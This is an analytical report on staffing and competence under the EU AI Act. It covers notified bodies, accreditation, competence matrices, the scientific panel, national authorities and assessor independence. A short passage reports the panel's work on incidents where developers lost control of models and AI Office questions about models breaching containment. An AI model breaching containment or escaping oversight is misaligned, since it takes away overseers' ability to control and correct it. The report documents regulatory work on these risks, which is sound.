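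The most serious remaining gap is in custom-made medical devices. AI in a product counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the product law requires an outside assessment, and medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from this. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that supports a diagnosis where a wrong decision could kill the patient. The software is in the highest risk class for medical devices, yet none of the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to it, including the one on human oversight. They think the legislator probably overlooked this and call for an urgent correction, which the Digital Omnibus did not make.

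The case for tying the AI rules to the product laws is that it spares manufacturers duplicate assessments and that product laws already sort devices by how dangerous they are. But most of these laws predate the AI Act, so their risk classes rarely reflect what AI adds to a product.

### Accredited bodies at the end of 2026

The German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced on 10 March that it was the first organisation accredited for biometric systems under the AI Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council (RvA) granted the accreditation, which covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. These categories match the three AIB codes, which the EU adopted four months later.

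BSI (2026), the British standards organisation that also certifies products, reported a "temporary accreditation" from RvA for the same three types two weeks after DEKRA. BSI does not say what conditions come with it. If RvA follows its practice for building products, it will want to watch BSI carry out an assessment before granting full accreditation.

*Notification*, a page from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that only notified bodies may perform conformity assessments under the Act. Both companies overstate their accreditation by presenting it as permission to assess, and neither company's announcement mentions a notification. DEKRA describes itself as "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment", and *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, calls it the first officially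 authorised organisation. Accreditation brings the companies close to notification, because it is the hardest evidence to obtain and shortens the objection period to two weeks.

A provider can check a body's status in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies. DEKRA and BSI, for example, have long been notified under other EU laws, so the provider should look for an entry under the AI Act itself and then for the codes that match its system.

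Public authorities have been slower than these companies, which was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Even a competent organisation cannot apply in a country that has no working notifying authority. The Commission has planned guidelines on the competences of assessment bodies and how they are designated, according to a document published by IPEX, the information exchange of the EU's parliaments.

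Whether there will be enough notified bodies depends heavily on the standards. Suppose, as an invented example, that four bodies can each complete 15 biometric assessments a year, and providers want to launch 150 new systems in the first year. If every system needs a notified body, the four bodies can assess 60 and the other 90 must wait. If the standards are ready and two-thirds of the providers use internal control, only 50 systems need a notified body, and the four bodies can assess them all. A body may therefore hesitate to hire assessors now, because a new standard could remove most of its customers.

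Demand for medical AI assessments is more predictable, because most manufacturers of medical AI need a notified body anyway. But the EU has misjudged this sector before, and in 2023 it extended the deadlines for older medical devices, in some cases to the end of 2028, partly because notified bodies could not certify them all in time under the new medical device law. The same organisations will have to do some of that work alongside the first AI assessments.

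## Qualifying the individual assessor

Accreditation covers an organisation, but an individual assessor reads the technical documentation and decides whether a test was good enough. No public authority licenses the assessor. The accreditation body and the notifying authority check whether the organisation has a sound way of choosing, testing and supervising its assessors, and the organisation then authorises each one itself. If an assessor leaves the Lyon laboratory from the earlier example for a competitor, the authorisation does not transfer, and the new employer has to evaluate them again.

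Accreditation bodies do look at some individuals. For certifiers of management systems, an International Accreditation Forum (IAF) document requires the assessment to cover a sample of staff and locations. IAS (2023), an American accreditation body, also asks for at least one approved auditor, or a pool of them, for each technical area in the requested scope. But a sample is a weak check on any one assessor. If three of a body's 20 assessors are incompetent and the accreditation body watches two at random, it has only a 28% chance of observing any of the three, so the body's own procedures have to find those it misses.

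### What the Act requires of staff and subcontractors

Two paragraphs of Article 31 deal with competence. Under paragraph 10, as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*, a notified body needs "the requisite competence in the specific field" for all its tasks, including those that others carry out on its behalf. Paragraph 11 requires "permanent availability of sufficient administrative, technical, legal and scientific personnel" with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI systems, of data and data computing, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

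The paragraph does not mention a degree, years of experience or an examination. It describes the staff as a whole, so a lawyer who cannot program and an engineer who has never studied law can both be assessors if the body combines them sensibly. Because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, the body also needs someone who can judge whether the stadium's reviewers will really verify matches separately. "Permanent availability" probably doesn't mean permanent employment contracts, but a body that starts looking for a specialist only when an application arrives would not meet that requirement.

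Paragraph 11 also limits a body's reliance on outsiders by requiring it to have enough competence of its own to evaluate their work. The Lyon laboratory may send face-identification software to an outside test centre, but someone on its staff must be able to recognise a badly designed test.

When a notified body subcontracts work or uses a subsidiary, Article 33 also requires it to ensure that the subcontractor or subsidiary meets the requirements of Article 31, inform the notifying authority and obtain the provider's agreement. The notified body remains fully responsible for the work. It must keep the documents on the subcontractor's qualifications and work available to the authority for five years after the subcontracting ends.

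These rules suit a test centre better than a freelance expert, because Article 31 also covers legal form, insurance and organisational structure. A freelancer who works under the body's own procedures may count as part of its personnel, though Article 33 does not settle this. EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, the accreditation standard for management system certifiers, does distinguish contracting individual auditors from outsourcing.

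### From competence criteria to withdrawal

The accreditation standards supply much of the detail missing from the Act. EN ISO/IEC 17065, which accreditation bodies prefer for the Act's Annex VII procedure, and EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 require assessors to go through much the same cycle. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation body, reproduces the competence clauses of EN ISO/IEC 17021-1.

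The body first writes down the knowledge and skills it requires for each function and each technical area. Auditing a company, reviewing the audit report and deciding on the certificate are different functions and may need different skills. The Lyon laboratory, for example, might require someone who examines face-identification software to be able to work out how many false matches to expect from a given error rate and database size.

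The laboratory then evaluates the person against these criteria before they take responsibility for any work. Typical methods are record reviews, interviews, examinations and observation. A CV can show that a candidate has worked on face recognition, but the laboratory would learn more by giving them an old file with a known defect, such as test images that also appear in the training data, and seeing whether they find it.

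EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to demonstrate that its evaluation methods are effective. An employer that assigns an overseer under Article 26(2) has no comparable duty.

If the candidate passes, the body formally authorises them for stated functions. The laboratory might authorise an engineer to examine documentation on image-based systems, but not to lead an audit or to assess generative AI. An experienced colleague would watch the engineer's first real assessments, and the laboratory would later recheck a sample of their reports. When the accreditation body witnesses an assessment, it is checking the laboratory, but a poor performance by the engineer would count against both.

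Neither standard gives an authorisation a fixed lifetime. The body has to keep monitoring competence, and it extends, restricts or withdraws an authorisation according to what it finds. A change in technology can also be a reason to revise an authorisation. An engineer who was competent to assess a conventional face matcher may not be competent to assess the product after the supplier rebuilds it on a general-purpose model.

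Jacobs and colleagues explain that auditors who certify a manufacturer's whole quality system also need product knowledge, and that the rules for it come from the clauses on staff in the inspection standard, EN ISO/IEC 17020.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a conformity assessment

The most detailed competence rules for AI auditors so far belong to a voluntary scheme, certification against ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard covers AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and processes for AI. In July 2025, ISO published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). It adds AI-specific rules to those of ISO/IEC 17021-1. Like NABCB, the American accreditation body ANAB lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the documents for its own programme, *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence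 Management Systems*.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets some competence requirements for every auditor and others for the audit team as a whole. According to the NABCB checklist, each auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems, auditing principles and how to monitor and measure an AI management system. Knowledge of the technical aspects of the audited activity may be spread across the team. Together, the team's members must know all the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 and be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously affected people back to the relevant part of the management system. According to a note, one person might not have all the necessary competences.

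The people who review the audit report and decide on the certificate need knowledge in the same areas as the auditors, and so do those who handle appeals. Otherwise a good audit could go to a manager who cannot question it.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular system meets the AI Act's requirements, so a supplier that holds one still needs a conformity assessment. The stadium system's supplier could have an excellent procedure for tracking errors and still sell software that makes too many.

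The assessment criteria also differ. ISO's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a working draft, records the objection that an organisation with a management system sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, which may fall short of what others would accept. It also records the view that certifying both the AI system and the organisation behind it is the strongest combination. The Act's Annex VII resembles that combination, but the notified body applies legal requirements that the supplier cannot choose.

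A supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can still save work by showing the notified body the risk assessments and monitoring records it already keeps for its auditor. According to ISO, product certification schemes under ISO/IEC 17065 can incorporate ISO/IEC 42006, so a notified body could use that standard's competence rules when it sets criteria for its own assessors.

### Degrees and years of experience in medical device law

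EU law can be much more specific about assessors than the AI Act is. Annex VII to the Medical Devices Regulation, *Requirements to be met by notified bodies* (2017), specifies qualifications for each kind of assessor. The table compares the annex with Articles 31 and 33 of the AI Act.

| | Medical Devices Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Education | A university or technical college degree, or equivalent, in a relevant subject such as medicine or engineering | No rule |
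| Experience of product reviewers | Four years with healthcare products or related activities, two of them on the device, the technology or the relevant science | "Experience and knowledge" of the relevant AI, with no duration |
| Experience of quality system auditors | Four years as above, two of them in quality management | The same general wording |
| Final decision | Only the body's own employees | No rule |
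| Subcontracting | Parts of an audit or product review, but never the whole | "Specific tasks", if the provider agrees |
| Record of who may do what | An up-to-date matrix, with reasons for each person's scope | No express rule |

Under the medical rules, a notified body may in exceptional cases authorise someone who cannot fully demonstrate the qualifications, but it has to justify this to the authority that supervises it. Guidance from NBOG, a group of authorities that oversee medical notified bodies, includes a form that a supervisor can check in minutes. It lists each assessor's degrees, jobs and courses, with dates.

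The best argument for fixed minimums is that they are easy to check. An authority in one country can immediately tell whether a body in another has met them, and a body under pressure to finish assessments cannot send a recent graduate unnoticed. The AI Act's wording gives each authority more room to set its own standard. Since most providers may choose any notified body with the right scope, a body with low standards in one country could attract customers from across the EU.

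But years of experience may be a poor measure of skill. In the Australian passport studies described earlier, long-serving officers were no better at comparing faces than new recruits. Experience with AI also goes out of date quickly, and someone who spent four years on image classifiers may know little about AI agents. A fixed minimum could exclude a capable researcher with two years in biometric testing and admit someone with four years of less relevant work. The medical rules require specific criteria for assessing software but do not mention AI, so a reviewer could meet the four-year rule without ever having examined a machine learning model.

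Minimum experience requirements also determine where assessors come from. European Commission guidance concludes that medical notified bodies should usually hire people who have worked in industry. These hires must generally wait three years before assessing a former employer. Few companies make face-identification systems, so under a similar rule for AI, a small body's specialist could be barred from assessing several of its likely customers.

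The EU does not appear ready to drop the medical minimums. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), part of a plan to simplify medical device law, would relax some staffing rules. For example, the people who take final decisions would no longer have to be employees of the notified body, as long as they were not external experts or subcontractors. The proposal would keep the degree and four-year requirements.

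The AI Act is probably right not to set a minimum number of years of experience while the technology is changing this fast, but it would benefit from adopting the record-keeping rules for medical devices. If a body keeps a matrix stating what each assessor may do, and why, it commits itself to reasons that an authority can challenge. Notifying authorities could ask for this matrix when they examine an application, without a change in the law.

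Assessors of medical AI will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules. A pharmacist with four years in device testing may qualify to review an insulin pump under the medical device rules, but the notified body will also need someone who understands how the pump's software was trained to recommend a dose.

### Certificates for individuals

An assessor can also earn personal certificates. ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. Such a body defines the tasks of a role, the competence the role requires and how candidates will be tested, and it sets conditions for renewing or withdrawing the certificate. An accreditation body can accredit the certifier for this work, which makes the examination more trustworthy.

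Some of these certificates concern AI management systems. TRECCERT, a certification company, has announced that it is the first organisation with ANAB accreditation to certify people in implementing and auditing such systems under ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate holder has therefore shown knowledge of a voluntary standard that overlaps only partly with what a notified body assesses.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit certificate (AAIA) to people who already hold a recognised auditing qualification. The examination covers AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and auditing tools and techniques. The AAIA is the closest of the private certificates discussed here to an assessor's job, but it is general enough that someone can pass without ever having tested a biometric system.

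The AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP) comes from IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. It tests knowledge of how AI works, which laws and frameworks apply to it, and how organisations should govern its development and use. The certificate suits a compliance officer or the legal member of an assessment team. Like the AAIA, it relies on multiple-choice questions, which can test whether candidates know that training data should be representative but not whether they can recognise when a real dataset is unrepresentative.

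The European standard for AI ethicists, EN 18274, is now finished. It reached public enquiry only in 2025 and was still a draft in DIN's *Kompetenzanforderungen für KI-Ethiker* (2026), dated 30 January, but BSI's catalogue entry, *EN 18274:2026* (2026), no longer has the "pr" that marks a draft. The standard sets out the knowledge, skills and attitudes an AI ethicist needs. CEN's draft listed eleven competences, including ethics-based auditing, impact assessment and telling ethical concerns from legal ones. EN 18274 describes a profession and has no examination of its own, although a certifier could build one on it.

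None of these credentials gives its holder legal standing under the AI Act. Article 31 does not mention them, and a notified body that hired only certificate holders would still have to prove its competence. The body can use a certificate as one piece of evidence when it evaluates a candidate, as an employer can with an overseer, and then test the skills the certificate did not cover.

### A competence matrix for a face-identification system

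Suppose the Lyon laboratory has three people available to assess the stadium system under Annex VII: an experienced auditor, a computer vision engineer and a lawyer. The laboratory rates each of them from 0 to 2 on each skill the assessment needs, using a scale that no authority prescribes. A 2 means the person can do that part of the assessment alone, a 1 means they can follow and question someone else's work on it, and a 0 means they can do neither.

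| Area | Skill | Auditor | Engineer | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Auditing technique | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| General | Basic knowledge of AI | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Legal | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Legal | Data protection and discrimination law | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Technical | Quality and risk management | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Technical | Machine learning on images, including training data | 0 | 2 | 0 |
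| Technical | Cybersecurity, including attempts to deceive the software | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Biometric | Measuring error rates when searching a database | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Biometric | How people verify matches | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Following the idea behind ISO/IEC 42006, the laboratory requires every team member to score at least 1 in auditing technique, AI and the Act's requirements, while the team can share the other skills. In each row, at least one member must also score 2. The team meets the requirements for the first seven rows but not for the two biometric ones.

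The row on error rates is easier to fix. The laboratory can subcontract the measurements to a biometric test centre if the stadium's supplier agrees. But the engineer must be able to judge the test centre's work, so the laboratory first sets the engineer a problem. The stadium has 50,000 visitors and a database of 500 people, and the supplier claims one false match per million comparisons. As evidence, the supplier reports a test of 100,000 comparisons with no false matches.

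Comparing every visitor with everyone in the database takes 50,000 × 500 = 25 million comparisons, so the claimed rate would produce about 25 false matches per game. The test is far too small to support that rate. When a test of *n* independent comparisons finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For this test, the limit is 3 in 100,000, or 750 false matches per game. An error-free test would need about three million comparisons to support the supplier's figure.

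A good candidate would also ask how many people took part. Comparing about 450 faces with one another yields 100,000 comparisons, but these are not independent because each face appears in hundreds of them, so the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. If the engineer finds these problems unaided, the laboratory can reasonably trust them to evaluate the test centre's report.

The last row is harder. The team has to judge whether the software's review screen lets two people verify a match separately, as Article 14(5) requires. The laboratory could engage a psychologist who studies face comparison, but nobody on the team could tell whether the psychologist's opinion was sound, and Article 31(11) requires the laboratory to have that ability in-house. It could ask a qualified colleague outside the team. Otherwise, it has to hire a specialist or train the auditor up to a 1 before bringing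 in the psychologist. If it can do none of these in time, it should decline the assignment.

The laboratory also needs someone who took no part in the evaluation to decide on the certificate, as EN ISO/IEC 17065 requires. That person must understand the biometric findings well enough to reject them.

The laboratory also depends heavily on the engineer, who has the matrix's only 2 in image-based machine learning and cybersecurity. If the engineer resigns, the laboratory no longer has "permanent availability" of the skills its notification for image-based systems is based on, and it must tell the notifying authority. Training a second engineer beforehand is expensive for a small laboratory, but cheaper than losing part of its scope during an assessment.

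## Experts who advise or work for public authorities

Public bodies choose some experts directly. The European Commission appoints a scientific panel, national authorities hire their own staff, and since July 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to bring in outside experts and auditors. None of these people needs accreditation. The Commission published detailed criteria for the panel, but the Act contains almost no rules on whom the AI Office may appoint.

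### How the Commission chose the scientific panel

Article 68 provides for a panel of independent experts to support enforcement of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and filled all 60 places on 1 June 2026.

According to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), applicants needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, as well as "proven scientific impact" on research into AI or its effects. They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

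- evaluating models
- assessing risks
- technical safeguards
- misuse and the risks of deployment
- offensive cyber capabilities
- AI companies' own security
- dangers that emerge from a model's behaviour
- measuring the computing power used in training

The call sought these skills for work on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and are used in chatbots. The implementing regulation also allows for expertise in "applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality", but the call lists discrimination and fundamental rights only as examples within broader areas. It does not mention biometric identification, recruitment or medical devices.

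The panel should also include one to three nationals of each EU country, and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable candidates apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. On the European Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members do, one more than the minimum, and every EU country has at least one member. The quotas make the panel more representative but can exclude good candidates. Germany already has three members, so a fourth German could only go on the reserve list, however well qualified.

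Most members work in academia. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

### Declarations of interest and pay

During their term, members may not work for, or have a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models if this could affect their independence. Under the call, the ban applied from the date of application, so a researcher who had left an AI company a month earlier could apply but had to declare the job.

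The declaration form covers employment, consulting, advisory boards and research funding over the past five years, including money that went to the applicant's institution. Applicants must also declare patents, relevant interests of their partner, children and parents, and any current investment of more than €10,000 in a company active in the panel's field. Someone with €9,000 in each of three AI companies would not normally have to list them under the investment question, although the form's last question covers anything else that could appear to undermine independence.

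Commission officials decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or exclude them from particular meetings, drafting work or votes. The Commission publishes the members' declarations, so outsiders can check whether it has overlooked something.

Members receive no salary. The Commission pays them only when they act as rapporteur (the member who leads a task) or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested, and it refunds their travel costs. The regulation gives no rate and refers to the Commission's general rules. As the regulation is worded, members who prepare a warning on their own initiative are not paid for it.

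These rules protect the panel's independence from AI companies better than its independence from the Commission. The Commission selects the members, assigns most of their tasks, judges their conflicts of interest and decides how to respond to their warnings. However, the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) points out that members may not take instructions from anyone. They can also start work without a request.

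### What the panel can do and has done

The panel's main task is to help the AI Office supervise general-purpose models. Its strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". A majority of the members must support an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide what to do. It can request documents, evaluate the model, start the process of requiring changes, or close the alert. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties.

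A rapporteur can also ask the Commission to request documents from a model's provider if at least a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give reasons. The implementing regulation does not expressly require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert, although a majority of the panel has voted for the alert. The Commission may also appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

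The panel's early work has all been about general-purpose models. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

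On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of its first projects, which cover evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The Commission's report on that meeting does not mention a qualified alert or any work on high-risk systems.

### Calling on the panel for a high-risk system

A qualified alert must concern a general-purpose model, so the panel cannot issue one about a recruitment tool. Under Article 69, however, Member States may call on the panel's experts to help enforce any part of the Act.

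Suppose that in 2028 a market surveillance authority suspects that the ranking tool marks down applicants with career breaks, but has no staff who can test this. The authority asks the AI Office for help, stating what it wants and why the help is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office weighs the request against the panel's capacity and the needs of other countries, and decides within two weeks of receiving all the information. If the Office agrees, the Commission, not the authority, appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. The authority decides what to do with their advice.

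A country may have to pay for the experts' help. The original Article 69 left the fees to the implementing regulation, which does not set any. The amended text, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, ties the fees to the rate the Commission pays. A small country should therefore not have to pay more per expert than the Commission does, but it cannot work out the cost from the law alone.

Capacity could become a problem. If each of the 27 Member States made two requests a year for three experts each, the panel would have to fill 162 places, or nearly three per expert, in addition to its work on general-purpose models.

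The members' expertise may also be a poor fit for high-risk systems. Someone who evaluates language models could probably help with a recruitment tool built on one, but may know little about how stadium staff compare faces or how an insulin pump fails. The current term ends in mid-2028, about six months after the rules for recruitment and biometric systems start to apply. The Commission could add these fields to the next call for experts without changing the law, since the implementing regulation already allows for experts in applied sectors.

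### The staff of national authorities

For most high-risk systems, a national authority's own staff will inspect employers that assign unfit overseers. They will also decide which organisations may become notified bodies, and will carry out the assessment when a police face-identification system needs an outside one.

*Article 70* of the AI Act requires each country to give its authorities enough permanently available staff with an "in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and data computing". These staff must also have expertise in data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, standards and the law. The Act does not require them to have a degree, pass an examination or have a minimum amount of experience, and the same is true for the staff of notified bodies.

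Each Member State must review these competence and resource requirements every year and update them if necessary. Every two years, it must also report to the Commission on its authorities' funding and staff and assess whether both are adequate. The first report was due on 2 August 2025, and the next is due four months before the Annex III rules start. The Commission passes the reports to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which may make recommendations. Article 70 sets no penalty for a Member State that judges its own resources inadequate.

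The reports may also be difficult to compare. In *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a June 2025 letter to the Member States, the European Commission asked how notifying authorities had secured enough people with expertise in information technology, AI and law. For the general report on resources, it only repeated the wording of the Act and did not ask how many AI specialists each authority employed or what those specialists could do.

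Many countries were late in naming an authority, so they were unlikely to have finished hiring. In a country-by-country survey, the Future of Life Institute found that by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, only nine Member States had designated both a notifying and a market surveillance authority. Another twelve had draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities, and six had designated none.

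| Member State | Position in June 2026 | What this means for staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | The Commissioner of Communications has both roles | One office needs the full range of expertise |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies monitor the market; a central AI office planned | The bodies must share AI specialists or each hire their own |
| Hungary | The national accreditation authority is the notifying authority | Staff already know how to evaluate assessment bodies but also need to understand AI |
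| Germany | Draft law names the Bundesnetzagentur for both roles | The agency can prepare, but its powers depend on parliament |
| Austria | No authority appointed; an AI service desk gives advice | No authority yet whose staff anyone could review |

The survey covers which authorities have been designated but not how many staff they have, and an authority with a legal mandate may still have nobody who can test a ranking tool. Under Ireland's model, Article 70(3) also leaves unclear whether every authority needs all the listed expertise or the country's authorities can cover it between them. A medicines regulator knows how a faulty insulin pump harms patients, so it makes sense for that regulator to supervise medical AI. But 15 separate teams of AI specialists would be expensive, and a shared team seems more realistic for a small country.

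### Outside experts for the AI Office

The AI Office needs its own expertise for the systems it now supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The amended Act requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources". Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* in October that the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

Article 75a(7), in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendment, lets the AI Office appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help it supervise these systems. The Office can also borrow experts, auditors and investigative teams from national authorities that agree to lend them.

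Suppose a company that trains a general-purpose model also sells a recruitment tool based on it, and a retail chain buys the tool. The AI Office supervises the company and could appoint a specialist to examine whether the tool's interface lets recruiters oversee it properly. But the Office's exclusive power covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group. Neither is true of the retail chain, so a national authority checks whether its recruiters are competent. If the recruiters keep accepting bad rankings, the two authorities will have to work out together whether the interface or the recruiters are at fault.

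The paragraph does not specify what qualifications an outside expert needs, what "independent" means or whether the expert must declare any interests. This gives the AI Office the flexibility to appoint, for example, a voice recognition specialist in the middle of an investigation. But a company facing a large fine has a strong reason to challenge the expert's credentials or ties to past clients. The AI Office could reduce the risk of such challenges by using the scientific panel's declaration form and publishing its reasons for each appointment.

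An expert's report has no legal effect by itself, but the AI Office can use it as evidence. If the AI Office finds a breach, it can order the company to comply, impose the fines described earlier, or set daily penalty payments until the company obeys. It can also recover its supervision costs from a company that broke the rules, including the cost of "human and technical resources", which presumably covers the outside expert's fee.

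### Testing support structures

Article 84 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". These structures perform the tasks that EU market surveillance law gives to Union testing facilities, such as testing products for the authorities. They must also provide independent technical or scientific advice when the Commission, the Board or a market surveillance authority asks for it.

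In the career-break example, a testing structure could run thousands of pairs of applications through the ranking tool, each pair identical except for the break, and the panel's experts could help the authority interpret the results. Article 69 requires the Commission to organise the two kinds of support efficiently.

Article 84 does not specify how the Commission should choose a testing structure or what its staff must know. There is demand for more public testing capacity, though mainly for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders in November to build the capacity to verify what AI companies report about their computing power and evaluation results.

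### The routes compared

Only the scientific panel has published criteria for choosing individuals. Article 70(3) lists the expertise an authority's staff must have but leaves the choice of people to the authority. Articles 75a(7) and 84 state no competence criteria.

| Route | Who selects | Competence required | Independence required | What a finding can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel, on general-purpose models | The Commission, after a public call | PhD or equivalent experience, scientific impact, and expertise in one of eight areas | No ties to AI providers that could affect independence; public declaration of interests | A qualified alert, which can lead to information requests, an evaluation or measures against the provider |
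| Scientific panel, at a Member State's request | The Commission, from among the panel's members | As above, matched to the task | As above | Advice, on which the national authority may act |
| Staff of a national authority | The authority, under national rules | In-depth understanding of AI and the other listed fields | The authority must act independently and impartially | Orders and fines against companies; approval or restriction of notified bodies |
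| Outside experts and auditors for the AI Office | The AI Office | "Specific expertise or knowledge", not defined | "Independent", not defined | Evidence for orders, fines and daily penalties |
| Testing support structure | The Commission designates the organisation | None stated in Article 84 | Its advice must be independent | Test results and advice, on which the Commission or a national authority may act |

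## Whether outside assessors are independent and effective

Public authorities pay their own experts, but a provider that needs a notified body chooses one and pays it. The AI Act's strict independence rules forbid most ties between an assessor and a provider, and this fee is the main tie they still allow.

### What Article 31 forbids

Article 31(4), as published on the AI Act Service Desk, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The Lyon laboratory from the earlier examples could not assess the stadium's face-identification system if the laboratory belonged to the supplier, the stadium operator or a rival software company.

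The rule on competitors can hardly limit a body to one customer per industry. A laboratory that specialises in face identification will assess several rival suppliers, and an ordinary contract with each is presumably lawful. The position is less clear when one supplier provides half of the laboratory's income, because Article 31 sets no limit on that share.

Article 31(5) bars the body, its top management and its assessment staff from direct involvement in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems. The ban includes systems the body doesn't assess, so the laboratory may not develop a recruitment tool. It also may not do anything that could conflict with its independent judgement, particularly consultancy. If the supplier's documentation fails to explain the system's error rates, the laboratory can refuse a certificate and give its reasons, but it can't write the missing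 explanation for a fee, because it would then be assessing its own work.

### The provider still chooses and pays

Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. Even without bribery, an assessor who doubts that a test was large enough has a reason to accept the provider's explanation rather than ask for three more months of testing, because the provider is then more likely to hire them again.

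The Act has several safeguards against this. Accreditation bodies and notifying authorities monitor notified bodies, which lose this line of business if an authority withdraws their designation. Under Annex VII, a provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and Article 45 requires notified bodies to tell each other about refusals. A provider therefore can't quietly try one body after another, but it can still start with the one reputed to be the most lenient.

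Article 31(9) also requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, unless the Member State bears the liability or carries out the assessment itself. An insurer might charge a careless body more, which would give it a reason to take more care. But this incentive depends on injured people being able to win claims against the body, which has proved difficult.

Article 31 of the AI Act lacks a common safeguard on pay. Under Decision 768/2008, the EU's standard template for product laws, the pay of a body's managers and assessors must not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. Article 31's general duty of impartiality probably rules out a bonus for each certificate, but an explicit ban would be easier to enforce.

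Most of these safeguards work only if someone discovers that an assessment body has been lenient. The certificate itself doesn't show this, so someone has to examine the system again to find out.

### A randomised trial with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should pay the assessor comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state regulator. About half kept the existing system, in which each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

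For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more.

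Under the existing system, auditors often invented their results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulates, a form of air pollution, but back-checks found 59% above it.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
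|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks that found readings in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as compliant | about 29% | about 5% |

The audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

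The old system in Gujarat already had safeguards like those in the AI Act. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate from the regulator every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose that certificate. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. These rules did little, partly because the regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them. European authorities may supervise more closely, but the trial suggests that the threat of losing a certificate may not be enough.

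The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. A second team can measure the same chimney again, but two assessors may disagree in good faith about whether an AI system's documentation is adequate.

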